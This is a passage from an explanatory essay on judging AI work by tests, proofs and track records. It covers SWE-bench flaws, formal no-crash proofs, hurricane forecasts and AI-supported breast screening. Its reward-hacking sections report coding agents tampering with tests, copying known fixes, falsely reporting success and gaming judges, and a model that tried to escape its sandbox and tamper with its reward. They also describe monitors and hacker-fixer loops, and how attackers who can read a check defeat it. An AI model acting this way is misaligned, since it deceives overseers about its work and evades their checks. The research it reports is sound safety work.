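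METR found far fewer false fails. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, across 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The two results are compatible. OpenAI chose tasks that a capable model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests, and an agent can still write a wrong patch for a task whose tests are unfair. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 per cent of the full 500, and finding one case in a sample of only 27 tasks can't rule out a rate of up to about 19 per cent.

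Unfair tests also make it hard to interpret a pass. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the request for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only about 16 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed more than 60 of the 82 flawed ones. Either it is very good at guessing function names that other people chose, or it had seen many of the answers. Having seen those answers would not help it with a principal's new task.

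OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that agents cannot solve 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks because the requests are ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. This time, some tests were also too lenient. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was low coverage, meaning that an incomplete solution could pass. Stricter tests would catch more incomplete solutions, but unless the request is expanded to match, they also tend to add requirements that a correct solution might not meet.

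### Taking the request and the tests from one source

One solution is to write the request and the tests from the same material. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this for 69 jobs, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which an agent keeps building on its own code. The material is something that defined the right behaviour before the benchmark existed, such as the official tests for a version of a programming language, a program known to be correct, or an old codebase. For example, an agent has to move a web application through successive versions of the framework it was built on. The tests replay recorded behaviour of the original application, adjusted only where the instructions specify a change. They check only the program's external behaviour, apart from a few stated rules about the code itself.

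The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in 18.5 per cent of its attempts, and on 38 of the 69 jobs no model ever succeeded. A good reference makes the failures believable, because the tests check for what the instructions asked for, but it doesn't make the work easy. Long chains are also hard to complete, because the average job has about eight steps and failing any one of them means the whole job fails.

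Bun's agents had advantages that the agents in Multi-step SWE lacked. They could run nearly all the deciding tests as often as they liked and keep repairing the code until everything passed, with an engineer watching. The agents in Multi-step SWE had two to four hours per step, and most of the deciding tests were hidden from them. When they failed, they had often checked the work only against their own expectations, stopped early and reported success. They may well have been trying to do the job, but a principal who relied on their reports would still have accepted bad work. She has further reason to hide some tests from agents that were rewarded in training for passing tests.

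### Proving that a library cannot crash

All these suites sample a program's behaviour. A proof can cover every input, if the principal is content with a narrower property.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by "fuzzing", which means feeding a library huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for a crash. A small program called an entry point passes the inputs to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for 239 entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

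Fuzzing can't show that a program has no bugs left. Bun's parsers went through 100 billion fuzzing runs, but there are about 1.1 trillion different five-byte inputs, so the runs could have covered at most 9 per cent of those. Fuzzers still find many bugs because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the program.

Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) describes a project whose proofs no person will read. As with Lean, a proof checker makes reading them unnecessary. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years, and it had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them. Such work used to be extremely labor-intensive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

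The statement to prove was short because it doesn't depend on what a library is for. A memory error means, roughly, that a program reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. That is wrong whether a library opens photographs or reads spreadsheets, so the same statement works for all 123. The proofs also cover any expectations that developers wrote into the code as assertions, which are lines stating what should be true at that point.

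The proofs rule out memory errors, which is valuable because attackers exploit them so often, and this doesn't require a full specification of what the library should do. But the proofs are little evidence that a library is otherwise any good. A photograph library that ignored its input and always returned a blank picture would easily pass, and an encryption library that used the same key for everyone could pass too.

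The guarantee also applies only to the program as compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that most laptops and servers don't use. A compiler produces different code for each type of processor, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over to others. The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and only the ways of calling the library that the entry points use. Even on RISC-V, it depends on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and a mistake in the model could hide a real crash.

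Other teams are working on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program running on Linux on x86, the processor family used in most servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Zellic and V12 work on compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem do, so users needn't trust the compiler.

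The Rust compiler gives a related guarantee with much less work, which was much of the reason for rewriting Bun. It rejects code that could misuse memory, except inside blocks the programmer marks "unsafe". Sumner said in July that about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code was in such blocks. Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries, which the Rust compiler doesn't check.

### How much there is to state

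Some engineers, including Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review it. The hard part is deciding what "correct" means for a given program.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but deny that such a run shows the code is correct. A proof covers only the description of the program and the properties that someone chose to state. If the model that writes the proof also writes the description, it can leave out the detail that causes a failure, and the proof will still succeed.

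Bun's regressions differ in how much someone would have to specify to rule them out. The stray byte and the filename limit both made the program crash, so a proof that it never crashes would have had to rule out both, even if nobody had mentioned filenames. Ruling out "oxfmtr" requires specifying what the screen should show, and ruling out the broken live updates requires specifying when a page should refresh and which files it depends on. Someone would have to write such a specification for every feature that users care about.

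In principle, a translation could be specified in one sentence by requiring a proof that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input. This would rule out all 19 regressions. But by July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the old one, and the proof would have required the agents to preserve those that affected its output. Such a proof also would not have satisfied METR's maintainers, because two programs can behave identically on every input even if only one is safe for the next developer to change.

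## Training a coding agent on the check itself

Developers like Sumner use tests to judge code that an agent has written. AI companies also use tests to train the agent. The agent attempts a programming task many times, a test suite accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. This happens regardless of why an attempt passed, so if the tests accept a result that nobody wanted, training strengthens the behaviour that produced it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check without doing the intended task.

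A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an agent tries an honest fix in 99 of every 100 attempts and a shortcut in the remaining one. Honest fixes pass the tests 20 per cent of the time, and the shortcut always passes. If each round of training favours a method in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of shortcuts to honest fixes grows fivefold each round. The agent takes the shortcut in 56 per cent of its attempts after three rounds and in 97 per cent after five. The share of its passes that are false rises from about 5 per cent at the start to about 86 per cent after three rounds.

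The tests stayed the same throughout, but the optimisation pressure grew. Optimisation pressure is the degree to which an agent has been trained, or is searching, to pass a particular check. A test suite that catches 90 per cent of an agent's errors before the agent is trained on it may catch far fewer afterwards, because training favours the errors the suite misses.

### When a reward is hackable

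In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when an agent could raise its score by doing worse work. They compare a true reward, which scores what the principal wants, with a proxy reward, which is the score used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. If the robot cleans only the attic, it scores 1 and the owner gets 1. If it cleans the bedroom and kitchen instead, it scores 0 and the owner gets 2. The proxy reward is higher for the option the owner values less, so it is hackable.

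Rewarding the attic and the bedroom works if the robot must pick one set of rooms and stick to it, because no set with a higher score is then worse for the owner. It can fail if the robot can also vary what it does from day to day. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen scores 1 a day on the proxy and is worth 2 a day to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on six days out of ten, and does nothing on the other four, averages 1.2 on both measures, so it gets the higher score despite being worth less to the owner.

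Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible behaviour in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives everything the same score. This is because a reward averages over what the agent does, so a small gain in something the proxy counts can outweigh any loss in something it ignores. For example, the robot's score rises if it cleans the bedroom slightly more often, even if it never cleans the kitchen. The result still holds when restricted to behaviour that scores close to the maximum, or to agents that are almost perfectly predictable.

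The result does not hold for an agent with a finite list of options that it cannot mix. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this exception but corrects it to exclude agents with only two options. A proxy can only rank two options correctly, reverse them or tie them, so no useful simplification is possible. In his own summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that the exception helps much in practice, because it relies on a proxy that is almost the same as the true reward.

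The theorem shows that worse behaviour can score higher, but it doesn't show that training will find that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict. It includes cases that could hardly matter. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would score badly on dishes, but nobody needs to worry that training will miss this option.

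Exact checks can also meet the theorem's condition. If a principal wants only a proof of a particular statement, a sound proof checker given the correct formal version of that statement accepts exactly what she wants. Tests of ordinary software are much less exact.

### Scalable, faithful and robust

In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models describes its experience of training coding agents. It says a check must be scalable, faithful, and robust. A scalable check uses few enough resources to run on the enormous number of attempts that training needs. A faithful check gives results that reflect what the user wanted and not some narrow substitute. A robust check stays faithful on unusual inputs and as the agent gets better at passing it.

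The team thinks most checks have two of the three qualities. Tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. A language model acting as judge is also cheap to run and can assess much more, but a stronger agent learns to exploit it. Expert reviewers accurately judge what users want and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them.

In the team's work on web pages, the first check was not robust. A model judged pages from their code and screenshots, and the agent in training learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then had the judge's software operate each page in a real browser, clicking and filling in forms, and scored what happened. Code length stayed stable, and the agent did better on pages outside its training set. A better check of the result was enough, so nobody had to watch how the agent wrote the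 code.

For bug fixes, the team builds training tasks automatically from public projects, in much the same form as those in SWE-bench. An automatic procedure confirms that the old code fails the tests and the human fix passes them, but this doesn't show that the tests check for the requested change. Some requests were a few words long or referred to a private chat. Some tests checked an unrelated feature, or passed only if the code repeated a spelling mistake from the original fix.

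The team therefore has an AI agent examine each task before training. The agent reads the request, the tests and the code, runs commands, and decides whether the request is clear and whether the tests match it. With worked examples and the original fix to consult, it scored about 81 on matching and 91 on clarity, where 100 is perfect agreement with human annotators. Training on the tasks that passed this filter gave better results on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The filter also flagged tasks as defective much more often when no attempt had solved them, a pattern OpenAI also found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

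### Monitoring how the agent made a patch

A well-matched test can still accept a patch that the agent got by a shortcut. The Qwen team removed later versions of the code from the training environments and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, then reviewed what a trained agent did. The agent passed the tests in about 60 per cent of all attempts, 47 per cent of those where it interfered with the tests, and 72 per cent of those where it found a copy of the solution. The team concludes that the restrictions removed much of the gain from known shortcuts but not the gain from searching for answers. These figures are only correlations, and an agent may well be more likely to tamper with tests when it is already failing.

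To fix this, the team used a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, which records the commands, the files opened and edited, network use and the final patch. If the log matches a pattern on a list of suspicious behaviour, the agent loses reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks through a sample of new attempts, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the list.

*The Verification Horizon* uses three versions of SWE-bench to compare agents trained with and without the monitor. A "hacked" solution passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a "clean" one passes without triggering it. The last column is the sum of the two, and all figures are percentages of attempts.

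| Benchmark | Clean, without → with monitor | Hacked, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| **Average** | **40.22 → 60.53** | **28.57 → 0.56** | **68.79 → 61.09** |

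The agent trained without the monitor had higher pass rates on all three benchmarks, but it cheated in more than a third of its attempts. A principal who compared only pass rates would have chosen that agent.

The comparison's main weakness is that the same monitor set the penalty and measured the result, so an agent that had learned a shortcut missing from the list would count as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk because they include attempts that passed without triggering the monitor, but an independent reviewer's count would be stronger evidence.

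The remedy involved supervising the agent's behaviour as well as checking the result, but it did not need interpretability. The team could not have learned what it needed to know from the final patch alone. If an agent copies the fix that the project itself later adopted, the patch is correct, and a principal who just wants the bug gone has no reason to complain. But the developer wanted an agent that can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, so for the developer the copied patch is a false pass.

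### Repairing the tests

The Qwen team mostly monitored the agent and left its tests unchanged. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the tests instead. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at the command line. They told three leading models to pass each task without doing the work, and did not show them the tests. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. An AI judge decided which passes were cheating, and the researchers checked 49 tasks by hand and found none wrongly labelled as cheating.

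This figure does not measure how often agents cheat without being asked to. It probably understates how many tests have holes, since it includes only the holes that these models found. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, gives 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22 per cent. Both papers report 3,632 cheating attempts, so the difference seems to come from how they count tasks and not from new attacks.

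The repairs use three AI agents. An attacker looks for a way to pass the check without doing the task, a fixer changes the check to block it, and a solver does the task honestly to make sure the new check still accepts good work. Then the attacker tries again. The attacker is allowed to read the check, which makes up for it being weaker than the models the check will later test.

Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired checks with exploits that others had published. On KernelBench, where agents write fast numerical programs for graphics processors, the exploits' success rate fell from 62 per cent to 0. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which range from debugging to setting up software, it fell only from 50 to 39 per cent.

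One reason for the difference is that all the KernelBench tasks in the study share a single checker, which compares a program's output with that of a reference program and measures the speed. A repair made for one task therefore protects all of them, and the final checker combined repairs from 13 tasks. Because the checker is shared, the researchers could test it on one task, multiplying two square matrices, but this means the fall to zero was shown for only one checker. Each Terminal Bench task needs its own tests, so a fixer has to work out separately what counts as completing each one.

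Some of those jobs leave nothing to check. One task asks the agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but in the test environment the result looks the same as if the agent had just deleted it. No change to the test can tell the two apart, though a different environment might.

Blocking exploits also produced false fails. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed dropped from 76.1 to 65.2 per cent. In one task, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which also ruled out legitimate solutions that set up the problem differently. On KernelBench, the researchers had saved money by using a fixed reference solution in place of the solver, and that solution never used the standard way of submitting a program. The final checker rejected this method, so it accepted none of the honest solutions. Rejecting everything is an example of Skalse's other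 unhackable case, a reward that gives everything the same score. After a further repair relaxed two of the defences, the checker accepted 98 per cent of one model's honest solutions and 92 per cent of another's, and the published exploits still failed.

Open-ended tasks are easier to protect than the figure of 39 per cent suggests. Zeng and colleagues first moved the grading to a separate environment that the agent could not alter, passing on only the files the job was supposed to produce, and then ran a similar repair loop. Across three strong models and 102 Terminal Bench tasks, published exploits then worked in only 1 to 5 per cent of attempts, while the pass rate for honest attempts stayed within about two percentage points of the original. Much of the earlier weakness apparently came from grading the work where the agent could tamper with the process.

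Attackers who could read the repaired checks did far better, succeeding in 40 to 63 per cent of attempts on Terminal Bench and 44 to 81 per cent on KernelBench. So the numerical tasks were no safer once the attacker knew the check. Unlike Freivalds' method, these checks depend partly on the agent not knowing them. An agent in training usually can't read the check, but it can learn a good deal about it from the thousands of verdicts it receives.

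### Whether a fixed check can last

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the "policy" is the agent in training. If this holds generally, developers would have to keep improving their checks for as long as they keep improving their agents.

The team supports this partly by citing Skalse and colleagues, and calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of training on an imperfect objective, but the theorem they cite shows only that it is possible. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which is related to Turing's result about halting and implies that no method can decide every interesting question about what a program does. But as Christiano argued about halting programs, a principal can reject whatever she can't confirm. The monitor experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because the team compared a monitor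 they kept updating with no monitor, rather than with one left unchanged.

Evidence from successive models is mixed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined how agents had passed existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had passed. Cheating rose from 24 per cent of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent with the later Claude Fable 5, and among OpenAI's models from 2 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Qwen team would predict these increases, but the rate then fell to 11 per cent with Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero with GPT-6 Astra.

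Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the agents did not all run under the same conditions, and some may have had less access to the answers. The fall does show that a more capable agent does not necessarily cheat more. The Qwen team's claim is mainly about what an agent can do, which is separate from what its training has encouraged it to do.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 256 programming tasks with known weaknesses in their checks. With no countermeasure, 36.9 per cent of all attempts during training were hacks, meaning that they exploited a weakness in the check. In the main experiment, when the agent used an exploit, the researchers let it keep its reward but repaired the check for later attempts, so it gained nothing at the time by hiding what it had done. Hacks fell to 0.06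 per cent of attempts. The trained agent truly solved 46.7 per cent of new tasks in at least one of eight tries, compared with 21.7 per cent without any countermeasure.

A fixed rule did nearly as well at stopping hacks. When the researchers left the checks unchanged and withheld the reward whenever evidence from running the code pointed to an exploit, hacks fell to 0.14 per cent. A penalty based on the model's written reasoning did not help. The agent trained with the fixed rule solved 38.3 per cent of the new tasks, so repairing the checks was better for learning. Removing every task on which the agent had cheated was worse than doing nothing. Only 5 of the 256 tasks were left after 55 steps, and hacks rose to 44.6 per cent of attempts.

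The fixed rule's success is weak evidence against the strict form of the Qwen team's claim, because the training lasted only 160 steps and a small model may never find the loopholes a leading one would. Lu and colleagues found some support for the claim, since repairing checks once before training worked less well than repairing them as the agent changed. Anthropic also reports that reward hacking gets harder to reduce in training as models advance.

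The claim is most plausible for tests that cover a small part of what the principal wants and that an agent can gradually learn to predict. Most ordinary software tests are like this. The claim is wrong about exact checks. More training will not help an agent guess the coin tosses in Freivalds' method, and the developers of a proof checker can fix a bug in its kernel without changing what counts as a proof.

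Repairs to ordinary tests are harder to confirm. In one case from Luo and colleagues, a repair blocked the route an agent had used to reach a hidden answer, and replaying the agent's old actions no longer worked. But the environment still contained another copy of the answer, which only new attempts by an agent free to look elsewhere could reveal. One of seven such attempts found it.

### Habits that carry over to other work

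A principal who only uses a finished agent puts her check under much less optimization pressure than a developer does in training. The agent may encounter her tests only once, and nothing it does on them changes how it behaves next time, though it can carry over habits from training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where models had cheated or could have done so. The company then gave the model other tasks in simulated situations. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several models that Anthropic had released misbehaved less.

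The experiment had a far higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training would, though they are not rare in normal training. When Anthropic stopped changes to its environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems including broken tasks, faulty settings and reward hacking. Earlier that year, it had discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking. Automated monitors had caught some of the flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

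## Weather forecasts and medical models judged by their record

A principal can check a proof with a proof checker, or code with a test suite, before using it, but can't check a forecast before acting on it. A mayor who has to decide on Monday whether to evacuate a coast that a storm may reach on Thursday can't wait to see whether the forecast is right. She can only check how earlier forecasts from the same source turned out, and assume that this one is about as reliable.

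### How forecasters score a hurricane model

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and strongest sustained wind of each storm for up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct each storm's actual path and strength, which they call the "best track". In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) define track error as the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same hour.

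Small errors can simply mean that the storms were easy to forecast. The center therefore also runs a baseline called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms but no information about the present state of the atmosphere. If the baseline's error is e_b and the forecast's error is e_f, then

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b.

For three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the baseline missed by 293.6 nautical miles on average and the official forecast missed by 85.2, giving the official forecast a skill of 71 per cent.

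The best track is partly a matter of judgement, since staff smooth out short wobbles and may place a storm 5 or 10 miles from where its eye was at that moment. This hardly matters when the forecasts miss by 80 miles. The center is also marking its own work, but any bias from that would presumably favour the official forecast, and in 2025 an outside model often beat it. Google DeepMind's AI model produces many possible futures for each storm, and the center scored their average. These are the mean track errors in nautical miles:

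| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The official errors differ a little from the season's averages because the comparison includes only forecasts that every model made. The DeepMind model's biggest lead was at four days in the eastern Pacific, where its error was 27 per cent smaller. It did less well on wind speed, where its three-day error matched the official forecast's in the Atlantic, at 14.6 knots, and was larger in the eastern Pacific, at 12.9 knots against 10.5.

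The official forecasters could also look at the model's output before issuing their own forecasts. In a National Weather Service Q&A, the center's Wallace Hogsett says staff and partners tested the new AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions, then used them as guidance during the 2025 season. The official forecasts' results therefore probably already reflect some of the model's skill.

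The model has done well again in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September its track errors at five days were as much as 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts, while its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. Those figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the first of the season formed in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted that this storm, Isaias, would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

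Average error doesn't measure how steady a forecast is from one update to the next, which also matters to the mayor. Human forecasters change their forecasts gradually, and Lowry writes that they knowingly give up some accuracy to do so, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast but jumped around far more at first. The center measures steadiness separately.

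### Why the record can stand in for an explanation

Nobody fully understands why the model is so accurate. Meteorologists had thought that forecasting a hurricane's strength required very fine-grained data, but this model uses a grid with squares 28 kilometres wide. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) calls the reason for its accuracy at this resolution "an open research question". The Hurricane Center uses the model anyway, which is reasonable given the model's record.

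Each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within five days, so the feedback delay in Catalini, Hui and Wu's cost formula is short. Cases also recur, with 538 official forecasts in the two oceans in 2025. The model can't have memorised the answers, as coding agents may have done with SWE-bench, because the weather it forecasts hasn't happened yet.

A hurricane forecast also doesn't change the hurricane's path, even when a good warning empties a town and saves lives. The model's error on past storms therefore measures the same accuracy that a mayor will rely on in the next one.

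Only forecasts made in advance have the advantage that nobody knows the answers yet. DeepMind's best-known result, that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, comes from tests on storms in 2023 and 2024 that were already over. Developers can try many versions of a model on past storms and keep the best one, so forecasts made during live seasons are stronger evidence.

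A record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Google DeepMind generated 50 predictions at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, and it has also released a later model. The new versions will probably do at least as well, but that expectation assumes they work much like the old ones internally, which the old scores can't confirm.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

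A model with an excellent record on ordinary storms can still fail on an extraordinary one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on different data. For one version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Because lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm, this took out roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For another version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested the versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

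The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts kept the pressure above 980 hectopascals, whereas Category 5 storms in this data go below 970. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its output gave no sign of a problem. It did as well as the other versions on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, so a principal comparing those scores would have had no reason to avoid it.

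Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet with strong storms removed from only one ocean. These versions did much better in that ocean, and predicted that all the Category 5 storms tested there would intensify. FourCastNet could apparently apply what it had learned from one tropical ocean to another, but not what it had learned from storms outside the tropics. Those storms can have equally low pressure but draw their energy from a different source.

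Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, warn against concluding from such failures that AI can't forecast unprecedented weather. Many of the models that have failed give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, such a model should forecast 40. A critic who examines only the days that reached 42 will then find every forecast two degrees too low, even though 40 was the correct average. A fairer test scores the probability that a model gives to a record, and includes the days when no record was broken so that false alarms count too.

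On that test, four AI models that each forecast a range of outcomes did better at almost every lead time than the leading European physics-based system on heat and cold that broke local records in 2022. For strong wind, their advantage shrank as the margin over the old record grew. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) likewise finds that such models miss far fewer heat records than the physics-based system.

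These results weaken the general claim about AI, but they don't explain the outcome of the hurricane experiment. Sun and colleagues compared versions of one model, so averaging should have dampened the forecasts of all of them, yet only the version trained without strong storms failed. A local record is also an easier test, because heat that has never occurred in one town may be common in another town in the training data.

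The reference data used to score a forecast can also be wrong. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a DeepMind model built with the same technique as its hurricane model. FGN located about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the European physics-based system, but its strongest winds were too weak. Its winds resembled those in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which it was first trained. ERA5 also understates the peak winds of cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim that this resemblance proves the cause, but if the model did inherit the error, scoring it against ERA5 would partly hide it. DeepMind also trained its hurricane model on observations of nearly 5,000 storms, which may be why that model did better on wind.

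### How many successes rule out a rare failure

If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, n trials without a failure rule out only those values of p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The limit is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

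After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about one in a thousand, because a system that failed that often would have nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record. For one of them, Melissa, which struck Jamaica, the official track forecast four days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off. DeepMind's model ranks best on the storm's track in slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Even if the model had forecast all three hurricanes well, the upper limit on its failure rate for such storms would be 63 per cent (using the exact formula, because 3/n doesn't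 work for so few cases). Getting the limit below 1 per cent would take about 300 such storms, all forecast well, or a hundred years at the 2025 rate. A principal can therefore check a single forecast within five days but may never learn how often the model fails on the worst storms.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The three-day Atlantic comparison between DeepMind's model and the official forecast covers 103 forecasts but at most 11 storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the effective sample size is closer to 11.

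The rule also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a thousand more successes with Category 1 storms would not have made the model any safer to use for a Category 5 storm.

### Breast screening in Sweden

If a radiologist misses a tumour on a screening mammogram, nobody may find out until the woman notices a lump, which can take years. The MASAI trial in Sweden dealt with this by comparing two large groups of women.

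Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with high scores. Radiologists still decided which women to call back. Because the assignment was random, any difference in results too large to be due to chance had to come from the screening method.

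| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings than screening without it. Roughly 1.5 per cent of women in both groups had false alarms.

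Finding more cancers isn't always better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better guide to what the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the rate of these cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI support. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that the rate did not rise by 20 per cent or more, and they did, since the top of the interval was just below that limit.

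The trial's estimated sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent (338 of 420) with AI support and 73.8 per cent (262 of 355) without it. Part of that gain could come from harmless cancers, since each one that screening finds raises the percentage.

This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, and obtaining it didn't require knowing how the AI system arrived at a score. The trial has not shown how well the system works without radiologists or whether fewer women die. Results on missed cancers came out more than three years after enrolment ended in December 2022, so a developer who updates the software every year will always be selling a version that no trial of this kind has tested.

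### When treatment distorts the record

MASAI compared outcomes when radiologists used the system with outcomes when they didn't. For many medical models, developers have only the records of patients whom doctors treated without the model, and those records can be badly misleading.

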